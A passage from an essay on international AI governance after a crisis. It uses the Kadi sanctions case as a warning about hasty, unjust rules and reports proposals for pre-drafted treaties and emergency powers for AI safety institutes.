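Rules that governments write in a hurry can be unjust as well as incomplete. In October 2001, five weeks after the September 11 attacks, a Security Council committee put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on its list of people suspected of supporting terrorism. Governments had to freeze his assets, though he had no hearing and could not see the evidence. The EU's highest court ruled in 2008 that this violated his rights. The Council did not create an ombudsperson to review such cases until December 2009, and it took him off the list in 2012.

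Something similar could happen to an AI company, or to a whole country's AI industry. Frightened governments might let a new regulator halt AI work on the basis of secret evidence, or give the two leading powers permanent control of the regulator. They might also write rules only for the kind of disaster that had just happened. If a terrorist used a downloadable model to make a biological weapon, they might ban such models and leave the largest developers' secret projects unregulated. Countries excluded from the negotiations would have little influence. Wilkinson and colleagues note that poorer countries had little say in the financial rules written after 2008, although the crisis had hurt them too.

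They want governments to prepare for a crisis by drafting "off-the-shelf" treaties with agreed red lines and by giving national AI safety institutes formal emergency powers, with clear conditions for using them. Companies and governments would also develop ways to shut down a model, and officials and experts would set up channels to talk to their counterparts in other countries.

This advice is sound even if a treaty is possible without a disaster. The Montreal Protocol gives some reason to think one is, because governments signed it before scientists had confirmed what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. A finished draft would save time in either case, since negotiators of earlier treaties spent most of their time on the text. The draft should cover appeals, voting and the expiry of emergency powers in particular detail, because governments trying to end a crisis will have little patience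 for limits on the body they are creating.
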